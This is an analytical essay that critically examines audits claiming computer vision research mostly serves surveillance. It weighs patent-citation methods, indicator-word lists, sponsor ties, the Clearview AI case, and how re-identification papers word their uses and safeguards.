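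Neither rule is obviously right. Counting every demonstration on people treats a detector of eighty kinds of object as though it were mainly for detecting people. But a model that sees only abstracts misses whatever researchers leave out of them. If the critics are right that researchers avoid mentioning people, the CSET method would miss the papers they worry about, so the 5.5 percent is not evidence against the charge of concealment.

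The choice of corpus also affects the estimate. CVPR is one very selective conference, while the CSET collection includes any English-language paper that the classifier recognized as computer vision. Nobody has published the share of CVPR papers that address the six tasks, so the size of the effect is a guess, but it is unlikely to be decisive. Across the regions that Acharya and colleagues compared, the share never exceeded about 8 percent, and even if CVPR had three times the overall rate, its share would be about 17 percent. The restriction to English lowers the CSET count a little, since most publications by China's security forces are in Chinese. Acharya and colleagues mention separate CSET work that found 470 computer vision publications between 2010 and 2019 from China's Ministry of Public Security, which runs domestic policing.

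Kalluri and colleagues sampled only papers cited by patents, and inventors may prefer papers with an obvious use, such as recognizing customers or detecting intruders. If so, the 90 percent figure is too high for the conference as a whole. Suppose patents cite a third of CVPR papers. Then we could be sure only that 30 percent of all the papers extract data about humans, because nobody coded the other two thirds. The true figure is surely higher than 30 percent, since the uncited papers also come from a field full of pictures of people, but we can't tell from the sample how much higher.

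Drawing the same number of pairs from every year also gives more weight to papers from years when the conference was small. If the team drew from a list of all the pairs, a paper with fifty citing patents was fifty times as likely to be drawn as a paper with one.

Sampling error is a minor problem by comparison. For a simple random sample, the usual 95 percent margin on 90 out of 100 is about six percentage points (1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100)). A method that allows for the ceiling at 100 percent gives a range of roughly 83 to 94 percent. The 71 percent for bodies and body parts has a range of about 61 to 79 percent. Both ranges are far above 5.5 percent. The single paper on non-human data is compatible with a true share of up to about 5 percent, so "only 1 percent" is less certain than it sounds.

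Surveillance therefore makes up most of the field only on a broad definition, which is the first prediction of the general-purpose view. The field-norm view also has some support, since people are hardly an incidental subject when 71 percent of the sampled papers concern human bodies or faces. But showing that this work is surveillance in the sense that worries most readers would require evidence about its purposes, and neither count contains any.

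### Counts since 2024

The closest thing to a newer count covers companies instead of papers. Garcia and Katirai (2026), in *The Weaponization of Computer Vision*, listed the sponsors of CVPR and its two main sister conferences between 2004 and 2024. They removed universities, publishers and other bodies that do not build the technology, which left 469 companies and research institutes. For each one, they searched its website, then the web, then six databases of arms makers and surveillance suppliers. They found military ties for 136 sponsors (29 percent) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15 percent), or 44 percent in all. About 30 percent of the sponsors with ties did not advertise them.

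The 15 percent figure undercounts surveillance companies because the researchers labeled sponsors involved in both military and surveillance work as military. In other ways the method is generous, since it counts a conglomerate with one police contract the same as a firm that sells only face recognition, although a separate label records the difference. One of the two researchers did most of the labeling, and the other checked only the sponsors labeled as surveillance.

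Garcia and Katirai also use a third definition, from the media scholar Christian Fuchs, in which surveillance involves potential or actual harm, coercion or domination. They reject the neutral definition of surveillance as attention to data about people. Fuchs's definition would exclude the car that brakes for pedestrians and perhaps the robot vacuum cleaner. When they label sponsors, however, they check only whether a sponsor's products monitor or collect data on individuals or populations, and do not test for harm. Harm is hard to judge from a company's website, and it would be even harder to judge from a paper.

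The results by subfield may rest on small samples. Of the sponsors in the face recognition industry, 83 percent were involved in surveillance, but that could mean only five companies out of six, since the analysis included categories with as few as three sponsors. The trend over time is more informative. Military ties go back to the earliest years on record, while surveillance companies were almost absent until about 2014 and then became more common, around the time deep learning made face recognition accurate enough to sell.

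Conference sponsorship doesn't show what share of papers are surveillance research, because a company may sponsor a conference to hire graduates and sell products that owe nothing to the work presented there. Sponsor lists do show who has an interest in the field, and they sometimes reveal a purpose that the papers don't. In 2020, a workshop at a computer vision conference ran a contest, with 151 participants, to make face verification less biased by gender and skin color. AnyVision, an Israeli company that supplies face recognition to the authorities in the Occupied Palestinian Territory, put up the prize money and helped label the dataset. Garcia and Katirai also give an example where the funder would be a misleading guide to the purpose of the work, NATO-funded research on finding buried landmines from the air for humanitarian purposes.

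Meanwhile, the conference's largest topics have changed. In 2025, its organizers listed "human face, body, pose, gesture, and movement" among the largest topic areas (CVPR, 2025). A year later, that area was not among the five with the most submissions (CVPR, 2026). Those five included image and video generation, combinations of vision with language, 3D reconstruction, and medical and biological imaging, which had grown substantially. The two lists may not use the same measure, so the area's decline could be slight.

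Newer topics are hard to classify under either scheme. A model that generates videos of people may extract no data from anyone on camera, though it was trained on footage of real people. A model that answers any question about an image can count a crowd or describe a face even if the paper's abstract mentions neither. Of the work that a literal reading of "human body parts" would include, medical imaging is the least like surveillance. An audit of 2026 papers under either team's rules would probably produce a figure as disputed as the earlier ones, and for more reasons.

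### What a decisive audit would sample and code

A better audit would sample from all papers, whether or not a patent cites them. CVPR accepted 4,089 of 16,092 submissions in 2026, and a random sample of 1,000 accepted papers would give a margin of error of about three percentage points at worst. The wider literature, including papers in Chinese, needs a separate sample. That sample should be larger because the share of surveillance papers may be small. Measuring a share of 5.5 percent to within one point would take about 2,000 papers. Marking which papers patents cite would then show how much the earlier audit's selection inflated its result.

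Two people should code every paper without seeing each other's answers, and the audit should report how often they agreed before discussing anything. Most importantly, the coders should record separately the things that a single label of "surveillance" runs together:

1. What data about people does the method use, if any, and is it central to the paper or only one example among many?
2. Does the method single out an individual and recognize that person again?
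3. What uses do the authors name, and do they name any at all?
4. Who paid for the work, and who supplied the data?

The answers to the first question give the total under a broad definition of surveillance, and the answers to the second give it under a narrow one. The third question bears more directly on normalization, because the critics have in mind papers that present a way to follow a person across a city and name no use for it.

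The answers would also show how well a model does when it sees only abstracts. If it misses few of the papers about following individuals, the CSET figure is a fair guide to the narrow kind of surveillance. If it misses many, the wording of the abstracts is hiding them. A language model could then code the remaining thousands of papers from their full text and figures, and the hand-coded sample could be used to check its errors. Publishing the codes for each paper would let readers who reject the auditors' definition apply their own.

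## What links from papers to patents show

Kalluri and colleagues read 100 papers by hand and wrote software to look for signs of surveillance in every patent linked to a CVPR paper. This let them compare decades, institutions and countries. *Nature* published the study in 2025, and Trinity College Dublin announced it with its best-known result, a fivefold increase in papers linked to surveillance patents. The numbers below come from the 2023 preprint.

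### How the software counts a paper

The audit has four steps:

1. Collect the papers that CVPR published between 1990 and 2020. The conference did not meet in 1990, 1995 or 2002.
2. Link each paper to its downstream patents, the patents that cite it, using a public dataset by Matt Marx and Aaron Fuegi.
3. Search the abstract and body of each patent for 57 surveillance indicator words. A patent that contains at least one of them is a surveillance patent.
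4. Count a paper as used in surveillance if at least one surveillance patent cites it.

The fourth step matters most. If 41 patents cite a paper, and 40 are about medical scans and one is about shop cameras, the paper counts the same as if all 41 were about shop cameras.

The links are accurate. Marx and Fuegi (2022), in *Reliance on science by inventors*, tested their software on 5,939 citations that people had checked by hand. At the setting they chose, 99.4 percent of the links it reports are correct (precision), and it finds 78 percent of the citations that exist (recall). These rates are for citations to science in general, so they may differ somewhat for computer vision conference papers.

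Because of the missing citations, a paper cited by only one patent has about a 22 percent chance of dropping out of the audit, while a paper cited by five will almost certainly stay in. The sample therefore leans toward papers with many citing patents, which have the most chances to match an indicator word. Missing citations also bias the results in the opposite direction, because the audit misses some surveillance patents that cite the papers it keeps.

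### The fivefold rise

A patent usually appears three or four years after the paper it cites, so the team left out papers from 2018 and 2019, which had had less time to be cited. This also left eight conference years in each of the two decades the team compared. The last two rows of this table are derived from the first two.

| | 1990s | 2010s | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers that patents cite | 664 | 2,327 | 3.5 times |
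| Share with a surveillance patent | 50% | 79% | 1.6 times |
| Papers with a surveillance patent | about 332 | about 1,838 | 5.5 times |
| Papers with only other patents | about 332 | about 489 | 1.5 times |

Most of the fivefold rise in papers with surveillance patents comes from growth in the number of papers that patents cite. If the surveillance share had stayed at 50 percent, the 2010s would still have produced about 1,160 such papers, 3.5 times as many as the 1990s. The higher share accounts for the other 675 or so. The 1.6-fold rise in the share is a better measure of whether the field's character changed, because the 3.5-fold growth mostly reflects a bigger conference and more patenting.

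Kalluri and colleagues describe the number of papers with only non-surveillance patents as relatively stable. By their own percentages it grew by almost half.

The rise in the share is more striking than it looks because papers from the 2010s have had much less time to be linked to a surveillance patent than papers from the 1990s, which have had two decades or more.

The totals are harder to follow. Kalluri and colleagues count 11,917 patented papers across the three decades, which would leave almost 9,000 for the 2000s, when the conference was much smaller than it later became. Perhaps the larger totals are of links between papers and patents rather than individual papers. The percentages could still be right, but readers cannot reproduce them from the published totals.

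The team also compared the titles of papers from the two decades, without using patents, to find the words most typical of each. "Shape", "edge" and "surfaces" were typical of the 1990s, and "semantic", "action" and "person" of the 2010s. This is good evidence that researchers turned toward people. It is weaker evidence of why they did, since computers in the 1990s could barely find the outline of an object, and researchers had to solve that before they could work on what a person in a video was doing.

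### How widely the majority holds

The claim that surveillance is a field-wide norm rests on a comparison of institutions, nations and subfields, each with at least ten papers that patents cite. For 74 percent of the institutions and 83 percent of the nations, most of those papers were cited by at least one surveillance patent.

In their main text, Kalluri and colleagues report that a majority of papers have a surveillance patent in 69 percent of subfields, but an appendix puts the share of subfields at 77 percent. The appendix describes subfields in which "at least half" of the papers have such a patent, and one of its charts covers only the 150 largest subfields. Either difference might explain the gap, but they do not reconcile the two figures.

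These results depend partly on the overall share. When well over half of all patented papers have a surveillance patent, most institutions will also have one for more than half of their patented papers, whatever their researchers think. If the overall share were 70 percent and every institution were alike, about 85 percent of institutions with ten papers would be above half, as would nearly all of the large ones. The actual figure is lower, at 74 percent, so institutions probably differ from one another, and a sizable minority mostly produce papers without surveillance patents. Some of these may have published more of their work in the 1990s. As the team intended, the result counts against the idea that a few rogue laboratories are responsible, but it does not show a uniform norm.

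Trinity College Dublin's announcement lists Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the Chinese University of Hong Kong as the institutions producing the most surveillance, and the United States, China and the United Kingdom as the top nations. The rankings are by number of papers, so they mostly reflect who publishes most. Acharya and colleagues found that American papers were less likely than most to address a surveillance task, which is compatible with the country's high rank by number of papers.

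Many of the subfields high on Kalluri and colleagues' list, such as "background subtraction" and "computer graphics", have no explicit connection to people. They take this as a sign of how far surveillance reaches, but it is also what one would expect if the methods are general, because a general tool turns up in every kind of patent. Background subtraction is an awkward example for both sides, since it separates whatever moves from a still scene, which is the natural first step for a fixed security camera. Deciding between the field-norm view and the general-purpose view would require knowing what proportion of each paper's citing patents are surveillance patents, but Kalluri and colleagues recorded only whether there was at least one. A usual proportion of one in forty would favor the general-purpose view much more than thirty in forty would.

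### The 57 words

The preprint lists the indicator words alphabetically. Sorted by subject, they are:

| Subject | Indicator words |
|---|---|
| Bodies | face, facial, facial recognition, hand, iris, irises, limb, torso |
| Kinds of people | caste, citizen, disability, ethnicity, female, friend, gender, kid, male, man, nonbinary, pedestrian, sex, sexuality, transgender, underage, woman, youth |
| Places and movement | airport, apartment, baggage, foot traffic, geolocation, license plate, office, street |
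| Policing, prison and war | army, combat, convict, crime, criminal, defense, enemy, felon, fraud, jail, military, penitentiary, prison, prisoner, reidentification, security, surveil, surveillance |
| Commerce and social media | ad, advertisement, purchase, recommend, social network |

The software must have matched whole words. Otherwise "ad" would have matched "advantage" and "load", and nearly every patent would have counted.

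Some of the words have other meanings in patents on cameras or graphics. A cube has faces, a camera lens has an iris, and electrical connectors are male or female. Others appear in standard phrases, such as "hand" in "on the other hand" and "office" in "Patent and Trademark Office", which is in the copyright notices of many American patents. American law also requires inventors who received federal money to name the agency that provided it, so a patent on image compression could match only because the Office of Naval Research or the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency funded the work.

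Other words indicate surveillance only in the broad sense. An app that lets people photograph a sofa and then recommends similar ones to buy would match twice.

The list also lacks several words one might expect, including "police", "crowd", "biometric", "border" and "person". A patent on following persons across a border would count only if it also contained one of the 57 words, though it probably would because patents are long.

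To choose the words, the team began with terms noted during the hand-coding. For each term, they read ten patents chosen at random from all those that contained it. They dropped unreliable words, such as "store", which can mean a shop but in these patents often refers to computer memory. They chose the final list by consensus.

Ten patents is a small sample. A word that had the wrong meaning in 26 percent of the patents containing it would still have the right meaning in all ten about 5 percent of the time (0.74 to the tenth power). Kalluri and colleagues do not report how many of the ten had to be right. They also checked each word separately, and small errors add up over a list. If each of the 57 words appeared with an irrelevant meaning in four of every thousand patents, independently of the others, about 20 percent of patents unrelated to surveillance would contain at least one.

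### A toy calculation

Errors add up again when the software moves from patents to papers. Suppose no patent in a corpus has anything to do with surveillance, but a share *f* of them contain an indicator word by accident. If *n* patents cite a paper and the matches are independent, the chance that the software flags the paper is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Patents citing the paper | Papers flagged if 5% of patents match by accident | Papers flagged if 20% match by accident |
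|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 2 | 10% | 36% |
| 5 | 23% | 67% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |

With a false-match rate of 20 percent per patent, the software wrongly flags 20 percent of papers with one citing patent and 67 percent of papers with five. The more patents cite a paper, the more likely it is to be mistaken for a surveillance paper.

The same effect could produce a trend. If papers from the 1990s typically had three citing patents and papers from the 2010s had seven, the flagged share in this imaginary corpus would rise from 49 percent to 79 percent, almost exactly what the audit found, even if none of the patents involved surveillance. I do not think that happened, because many of the real patents are plainly about watching people. But ruling out a contribution from this effect would require the number of citing patents per paper in each decade, which the preprint does not include.

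The team links the papers to more than 23,000 patents and counts more than 11,000 of them, a little under half, as surveillance patents. Yet 79 percent of the patented papers from the 2010s have a surveillance patent. The share of papers is higher because a paper needs only one matching patent to count.

Kalluri and colleagues call their counts lower bounds because, for a small number of patents, the software could obtain only the abstract and so would have missed any indicator words in the body. This shows that the software missed some patents, but a count is a lower bound only if it also includes nothing by mistake.

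The hand-coded sample supports them better. In that sample, 86 percent of the patents extracted data about humans, far more than the half or so that contain an indicator word. The two sets of patents are not quite comparable, since the hand-coded ones all cite papers from 2010 or later. Even so, the word list probably misses more surveillance in the broad sense than it wrongly includes, so 79 percent may be too low. The comparison doesn't help with surveillance in the narrow sense, because the hand-coders did not measure that either.

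### What a patent citation proves

Kalluri and colleagues write that surveillance patents "use" the papers they cite, but inventors cite papers for several reasons. *Discoverability matters* (2026), a study of how science reaches patents, summarizes the research on this. Some citations credit earlier science that the invention built on, while others meet a legal duty to disclose related work or provide background. Patent examiners add citations too. Some scholars regard the examiners' citations as noise unrelated to the inventor's thinking, and others think they often identify the most closely related work.

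Citations in the body of a patent are a better guide to what the inventors read than citations on its front page. Marx and Fuegi (2020), in *Understanding the Scientific Heritage of Innovation*, explain that front-page citations help define the patent's legal limits, so attorneys review them carefully. Citations in the body have no legal force and tend to come from the inventors themselves. Fewer than one in eight citations to science appear in both places.

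Companies also reuse front-page citations across patents almost 50 percent more often than body citations. If a company copies the same reference list into twenty patents, each paper on the list gets up to twenty chances to match an indicator word, even if nobody at the company opened the paper again. Marx and Fuegi's data record whether the applicant or an examiner supplied a citation, so repeating the audit with only the inventors' own citations would be fairly easy and would show how much of the result depends on lawyers and examiners.

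In interviews, 33 inventors at Belgian firms and research institutes judged half of the scientific references in their patents unimportant or mere background. Citations also missed some of the influence of science, since 30 percent of the patents that science had inspired cited none. These inventors worked in nanotechnology, biotechnology and the life sciences, so the rates for computer vision could be different.

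*Breaking Out of the Ivory Tower* (2023), a study of patents that cite research on how people interact with computers, concludes that patent citations are a valuable proxy for a field's impact on industry. That seems right for comparisons between large groups of papers, where much of the noise averages out. Noise matters more in this audit, because one stray citation is enough to count a paper as linked to surveillance.

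A patent also doesn't show that anyone built the invention. Companies sometimes patent an idea to block a competitor, or drop it later. To find out whether patents were in use, Giuri, Mariani and colleagues (2007) surveyed the inventors of 9,017 of them for *Inventors and invention processes in Europe*.

Plenty of surveillance technology also never appears in public patents. Wernick (2023), in *Ordre public exceptions for algorithmic surveillance patents*, notes that the industry relies on trade secrets and that armies often keep their technology secret even when they patent it. Wernick mostly opposes having European patent offices refuse surveillance patents on moral grounds, partly because publishing the patents opens the technology to public scrutiny. For example, Wernick's notes cite a press report about a Huawei patent that mentioned technology for spotting Uyghurs.

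### Patents that cite language research

*Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (Zhang, 2025) is a comparable study of natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with text and speech. Zhang took 21,104 papers from the field's three leading conferences and used Marx and Fuegi's data to find 20,218 links to them from American patents. A language model sorted the papers into 25 topics, and Zhang compared how often patents cite each topic.

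Patents cite papers on language modeling most, and also often cite work on speech processing, information retrieval and machine translation. They cite papers on ethics, bias and fairness least, although policy documents cite those papers most.

Topics that get more citations from other researchers also tend to get more from patents (the correlation is 0.65). Papers cited by at least one patent are also more than five times as likely as the average paper to be among the 1 percent that researchers cite most. If computer vision is similar, the papers in the audit are better known than the typical CVPR paper, and the work inventors use is close to what the field values. This is roughly what the field-norm view would predict, but it would also happen if both groups just recognized good methods.

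Zhang did not sort the patents by purpose, and some of the data lacked dates, so the study has no surveillance share or trend to compare with the audit's. But the patents that cite language papers could serve as a control group if someone searched them for the same 57 words. Patents on search engines and online shopping would presumably match "ad", "recommend" and "purchase" quite often. If the share of flagged papers came out near 79 percent, the word list would mostly be detecting the ordinary vocabulary of software patents. A much lower share would be good evidence that computer vision is unusual. Neither Zhang nor Kalluri and colleagues ran this test.

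### Clearview AI

Clearview AI is a case in which someone has traced the route from research to product, and it shows things that patent citations leave out. The New York company lets police upload a photo of a stranger and find other pictures of that person on the internet, with links to where they appear. Kashmir Hill, a New York Times reporter, learned of it in 2019 from documents released by the Atlanta police, and later wrote a book about it, *Your Face Belongs to Us*. The company's database had 3 billion faces when Hill learned of it, and 40 billion by the time of a talk by Hill that UVA Law published.

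Hoan Ton-That, the founder who built Clearview's system, had no background in face recognition. His earlier products included Facebook quizzes and an app that put Donald Trump's hair on people in photos. After moving to New York in 2016, he began reading academic papers on image recognition and machine learning. Hill credits his leap from the hair app to Clearview to open-source technology, which anyone with the technical skill can build on. Ton-That acknowledged his debt to researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and told Hill, "I was standing on the shoulders of giants."

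In a reply to a congressional committee, Clearview's lawyers at Tor Ekeland Law explained that a neural network turns each photo into a numerical code that the app can search. Researchers at Facebook and Google had already presented face recognition systems of this general kind at CVPR in 2014 and 2015. This shows that an outsider could build a strong system from what the field had published, though it does not prove that Ton-That used those papers.

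The photos came from public websites. Hill told EFF that one early source was the payment service Venmo, whose home page showed real transactions as they happened, with users' profile pictures. Ton-That's software visited the page every few seconds and collected millions of faces. Other companies got face photos from researchers, and some used MS-Celeb-1M, a public dataset of celebrity photos. When a company downloads a dataset, that leaves no patent citation either.

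According to Hill's account in Hendrix (2023), *Your Face Belongs to Us: A Conversation with Kashmir Hill*, Clearview first approached hotels, real estate firms and billionaires. A security executive at a real estate company, who had once worked for the New York police, liked the app and introduced Clearview to the police. Officers could then get a free trial with little more than an email address, and they used the app in real investigations before anyone independent had checked its accuracy. Clearview submitted its algorithm to NIST only years later.

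Some of the results were impressive. A detective in Gainesville, Florida, ran old unsolved fraud cases through the app and got many matches. In a child abuse case, a Department of Homeland Security officer found the suspect in the background of a stranger's Instagram photo, and the department subscribed.

Both sides of the argument about normalization can use this history. Hill asked people who had worked on face recognition from the 1970s to the 1990s whether they had thought about where it might lead. They said computers were so bad at it then that they couldn't have imagined a world like today's, which supports the general-purpose view. But Hill found that everyone in the chain assumed someone else would deal with the social implications once the technology worked. By the time it did work, some people clearly could foresee the uses. Google and Facebook had built similar tools internally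 and decided not to release them, which is why Hill calls Clearview more of an ethical breakthrough than a technological one.

Patents add little to this story. Biometric Update's *Clearview granted patent for building biometric training dataset by USPTO* reports that the company received a patent in 2022 on its method of preparing training data, about three years after police began using its app. The patent's title contains the words "facial recognition", so the audit's software would have classified it as a surveillance patent. When Hill first looked the company up, its website carried the slogan "artificial intelligence for a better world" and did not mention facial recognition.

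## How papers word the surveillance uses of their methods

Kalluri and colleagues argue that computer vision researchers often leave surveillance out of their papers, much as Clearview left facial recognition off its early website. In their account, some researchers define "object" to include people and then write only about objects. Others never mention people, even though people appear in their figures or datasets.

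### The dispute over "object"

One paper explicitly defines "objects" as both the things in a video and the body parts touching them. Others don't mention people in their text. One of these, on classifying objects, has the labels "person" and "person sitting" in 3-point type in its first figure. Another, on finding the parts of an image that stand out, doesn't mention people in its figures either, but its datasets include images of people walking on a sidewalk.

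Kalluri and colleagues think the two habits support each other. Once some researchers have established that people are a kind of object, others can write only about objects and rely on colleagues to understand that the method works on people. A journalist or regulator will not understand this, and people can become the main target without leaving a "textual trace". The preprint calls such language pervasive, but it gives only examples the team noticed while coding papers and patents, not a count.

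In interviews with 404 Media, two members of the team also criticized the word "object". Myra Cheng called it literally dehumanizing and said that it makes it easier to separate a method from its consequences. Pratyusha Ria Kalluri said that patent lawyers had made a concerted effort to turn this use into legal precedent. Inventors have an ordinary reason to want that, since a patent on tracking objects covers more than one on tracking people.

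In computer vision, "object" is a technical term for anything a system can detect. A detector works from a list of categories that includes "person" along with "dog" and "bicycle". *Emergent AI Surveillance* (Nguyen, Stoykova and Arazo, 2025) uses YouTube-VIS, a public video collection with 40 object categories that anyone can look up. About 2,000 of its 8,430 labeled objects are people. Researchers also use the word when they aren't hiding that their work is about people. *ENTIRe-ID* (Yıldız and Kasım, 2024) describes using an "object detection model" and an "object-tracking" method to build a dataset for person re-identification, and it is clear from the paper's title that the objects are people.

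A better test than the word alone is whether an outsider could learn from the text that people are the target. The table shows the results of this test for the examples that Kalluri and colleagues chose.

| Document | Wording | Could an outsider tell? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on people handling things | "Objects" covers things and human body parts | Yes |
| Patent on analyzing images | "Objects such as people and vehicles" | Yes |
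| Paper on a surveillance system | People, vehicles and animals are all "moving objects" | Yes |
| Paper on dividing images into labeled regions | Face and pedestrian detection appear as early steps in object detection | Partly |
| Paper on classifying objects | No people in the text, tiny labels in a figure | No |
| Paper on regions that stand out | No people in the text or figures, only in the datasets | No |

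The examples that most clearly treat people as objects are the least secretive, because the writers explained what they meant. Elsewhere in the preprint, Kalluri and colleagues quote the surveillance-system paper for listing "people monitoring in public areas" among its applications. The two papers that fail the test are better evidence for the preprint's claim, but failing shows only that a reader could not tell that the objects included people. If a classifier has many labels, the authors may have left out "person" because they thought it no more worth mentioning than "chair". Concealment would be a more plausible explanation if nearly all the pictures showed people.

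Critics can fairly object that a definition in one paper doesn't help someone reading another. The American intelligence program's short description, which gives its aim as matching "the same object", fails the test, but its full announcement passes because it names people first. The test also covers only who the target is. A reader who sees the word "pedestrian" knows that people are involved, but not whether the camera is there to stop a car or to track a person.

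A proper test would take fairly little work, because Kalluri and colleagues have already coded a hundred papers using both the text and the figures. If another team coded the same papers from the text alone, the difference between the two sets of codes would measure how much the text leaves out.

### Title words

The preprint's comparison of paper titles from the 1990s and the 2010s is also relevant to concealment, though perhaps not in the way intended. It uses a method that political scientists developed to compare how rival parties talk. For each word, the method takes the logarithm of the ratio between the word's odds of appearing in one decade's titles and its odds in the other's. It then divides the result by an estimate of its error to produce a z-score, which keeps rare words from reaching the top of the list by luck. A Dirichlet prior pulls the estimates for rare words closer to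 zero.

Suppose the titles contain 10,000 words from the 1990s and 40,000 from the 2010s. One word appears 5 times in the earlier titles and 80 times in the later ones, and another appears once and then 16 times. Both words have become four times as common. Before any adjustment, the first has a z-score of about 3.0 and the second about 1.3, so only the first is convincing evidence of a change.

Kalluri and colleagues charted ten words strongly typical of each decade and concluded that the turn toward analyzing humans was among the most salient changes in the field. They left out "machine", "learning", "model", "neural" and "network" because the rise of neural networks was already well known, so their conclusion is about which other changes stand out.

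Words like "person" became more typical in titles, the part of a paper that most people see. This is some evidence against the charge of concealment, because such words would be expected to become rarer if researchers had become more secretive about people. The charge could still be true, since a field that works on people much more often may both name them more often and leave them out more often. Testing this would require taking only the papers whose data mostly show people and checking whether the share that mention people in the title or abstract has risen or fallen.

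### Object search that finds people

The argument about wording assumes that one word covers two different kinds of research, one on objects and one on people. Nguyen and colleagues tested whether the two are different. They studied instance search, in which a user supplies a picture of a particular thing, such as a suspect's car, and the system finds its other appearances in a large collection of video. The system cuts each object out of its background and turns it into a list of numbers, called an embedding. It learns to give similar embeddings to pictures of the same object, so a search only has to find the embeddings nearest to that of the user's picture.

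The team made two training sets of about 93,000 images from YouTube-VIS. One included 1,792 people. They removed every person from the other and balanced the sizes by randomly dropping other objects from the set with people. They then tested whether the resulting models could find a particular person. They measured this by mean average precision, which is 100 when every search ranks all the correct matches first. The table shows the scores for CLIP, one of the four model designs they tried, on YouTube clips and on Market-1501, the supermarket re-identification benchmark.

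| Model | YouTube clips | Market-1501 |
|---|---|---|
| Already trained on internet images, nothing added | 68.3 | 14.7 |
| Same, then trained on objects and people | 88.7 | 26.3 |
| Same, then trained on objects only | 86.8 | 23.5 |
| Trained from scratch on objects and people | 79.7 | 18.4 |
| Trained from scratch on objects only | 78.4 | 17.7 |

Removing the people made very little difference. Nguyen and colleagues emphasize the higher scores, but those models had already trained on internet images, many of which show people. The last row is better evidence, because that model had not trained on those images and still scored 78.4 on the clips.

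The best object-only result in the table on Market-1501, which uses images from separate surveillance cameras, is a much less alarming 23.5. The YouTube clips are easier because the pictures of a person come from one short video, with the same clothes and usually the same light. A purpose-built re-identification method from 2024 scored 79.5 on Market-1501 after training on three other datasets. An object-search model is thus a poor tool for following people between cameras, though it has some ability to do so without being designed for it.

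Nguyen and colleagues tried two ways to remove the ability to find people in the clips. In index exclusion, a separate detector looks for people and keeps their embeddings out of the searchable database. This cut the score for finding people from 86.8 to 4.4 and hardly affected searches for other things. Confusion loss changes training to push pictures of the same person apart. It brought the score for people to 10.6 but lowered the score for everything else from 89.9 to 82.8. Using both safeguards brought the score for people down to 1.7.

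Both have weak points. If the detector fails to recognize some groups of people as people, they stay searchable while everyone else disappears from the index. The operator could presumably also turn the exclusion off. Confusion loss is built into the model, but a user can partly get around it by searching for part of a person. On CUHK03, another re-identification benchmark, it reduced the score for searches with a whole person to 0.6, but the score was 6.1 with a crop from the middle of the body and 4.1 with a bag. Confusion loss also requires pictures of people for training, so a developer who had avoided them for privacy would have to collect some.

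Both sides of the argument can cite the experiment. Critics can say that object research can't be separated from people research, since whatever lets a model tell two backpacks apart also lets it tell their wearers apart. Defenders can say that "object" was accurate all along, because the model processes a person like anything else with a color and a shape. The result counts more clearly against the claim that authors fully anticipate the surveillance uses of their work. A researcher who trained on cars and dogs could have published an object-search method in good faith, without knowing that it could pick out individuals. That excuse is weaker now that Nguyen and colleagues have published their findings.

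Wording may also have legal effects. Nguyen and colleagues argue that European rules on biometric data probably don't cover matching people by their clothes and build, because those features are neither unique nor stable. A system sold for finding objects could then follow people without meeting the requirements for systems that identify them.

### Papers that name the use

Many re-identification researchers name surveillance as a use of their methods, and some add an impact statement, a passage on the work's possible social effects that several conferences now require. Four papers from 2024 and 2025 illustrate how they word this, though the papers are not a random sample.

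Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) open *LLaVA-ReID* with Sherlock Holmes questioning a witness about a suspect in a plaid shirt. Their system searches a gallery of pedestrian images, asks the witness whatever would best separate the leading candidates, and searches again. When a language model answered as the witness, five questions raised the share of searches that put the right person first from 36 percent to 73 percent. Their impact statement lists finding missing children and elderly people first, and finding suspects after that. They then raise concerns about privacy and surveillance and call for safeguards, including informed consent.

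Lu and colleagues start with missing children, which is strange because their introduction is about catching a criminal. Their mention of informed consent is stranger, because nobody asks a suspect for it, and the other people in the gallery would not know about the search. They also leave out risks that are specific to their design. The system returns the closest match in the gallery, so it would return somebody else if the real culprit never walked past the camera. In the experiments, the right person is always in the gallery. Some of the system's questions deliberately include false assumptions to jog the witness's memory, though psychologists have known for decades that misleading questions can change what witnesses remember.

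The purpose-built method that scored 79.5 comes from Cho, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Person Re-identification via Balancing Alignment and Uniformity*. Their abstract and introduction present re-identification as a matching problem and name no use for it. In the last appendix, on broader impacts, they suggest that the method might help with face recognition and reduce bias, then warn that it could contribute to tracking people without consent. They also advise against using datasets with known ethical problems, and accordingly did not train on DukeMTMC-ReID, which its creators had taken down. Their method had the best average score in their comparison, although nine of the earlier results relied on that dataset.

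In *Privacy-Preserving Person Re-Identification from Temporal Sequences with Transformer and Hungarian Optimization*, Delécluse, Wannous and Guimas (2025) present a system that matches each person entering a place, such as a transport hub, with the same person leaving. It uses overhead depth cameras, which record distances instead of colors and do not show faces. In the ethics statement, they write that such images make people hard to recognize and that the study therefore needed no ethics board review.

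Yet the system recognizes people. On the largest dataset, the depth-only version's first choice was right 88 percent of the time, and pairing all the entries and exits at once raised this to 95 percent. Using overhead depth images does improve privacy, because they are not much use for looking up a name. But Delécluse and colleagues write as if people could be identified only by their faces, when their own results depend on body shape and movement. They also describe the data as exclusively overhead depth images, although some of their experiments used color images and one dataset was filmed from the front.

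Yıldız and Kasım are the most direct of the four. In their first paragraph they list urban surveillance, public safety, retail analytics and crowd management, and mention the advantages for law enforcement. Their dataset, which is meant for re-identification, has 4.45 million images of 13,540 people from 37 public internet cameras. Their privacy section is one paragraph about blurring faces. Blurring protects people from face recognition but hardly at all from re-identification, since by their own measurements it lowers re-identification scores by only one or two points out of 100.

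All four titles make it clear, even to an outsider, that people are the target, and none of the papers obscures this with the word "object". Privacy concerns also influenced some teams' choice of dataset or sensor and their use of blurring. But none of the teams explains why the benefits justify the risks, and they mostly leave the safeguards they recommend to others. The papers are fairly good evidence that surveillance uses are normal enough to need no defense, but they count against the idea that such uses need no mention.

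### The habit from inside

Raman and colleagues attribute such wording to abstraction, the practice of dropping details that don't matter for the task, which computer science students learn when they write their first functions. This explanation doesn't require anyone to be hiding anything. Raman and colleagues accept abstraction in general but criticize what they call ungrounded abstraction, which drops details that matter to the stated goal or puts people at risk. By that standard, the word "object" is harmless in an equation but a problem in a description of what a system is for.

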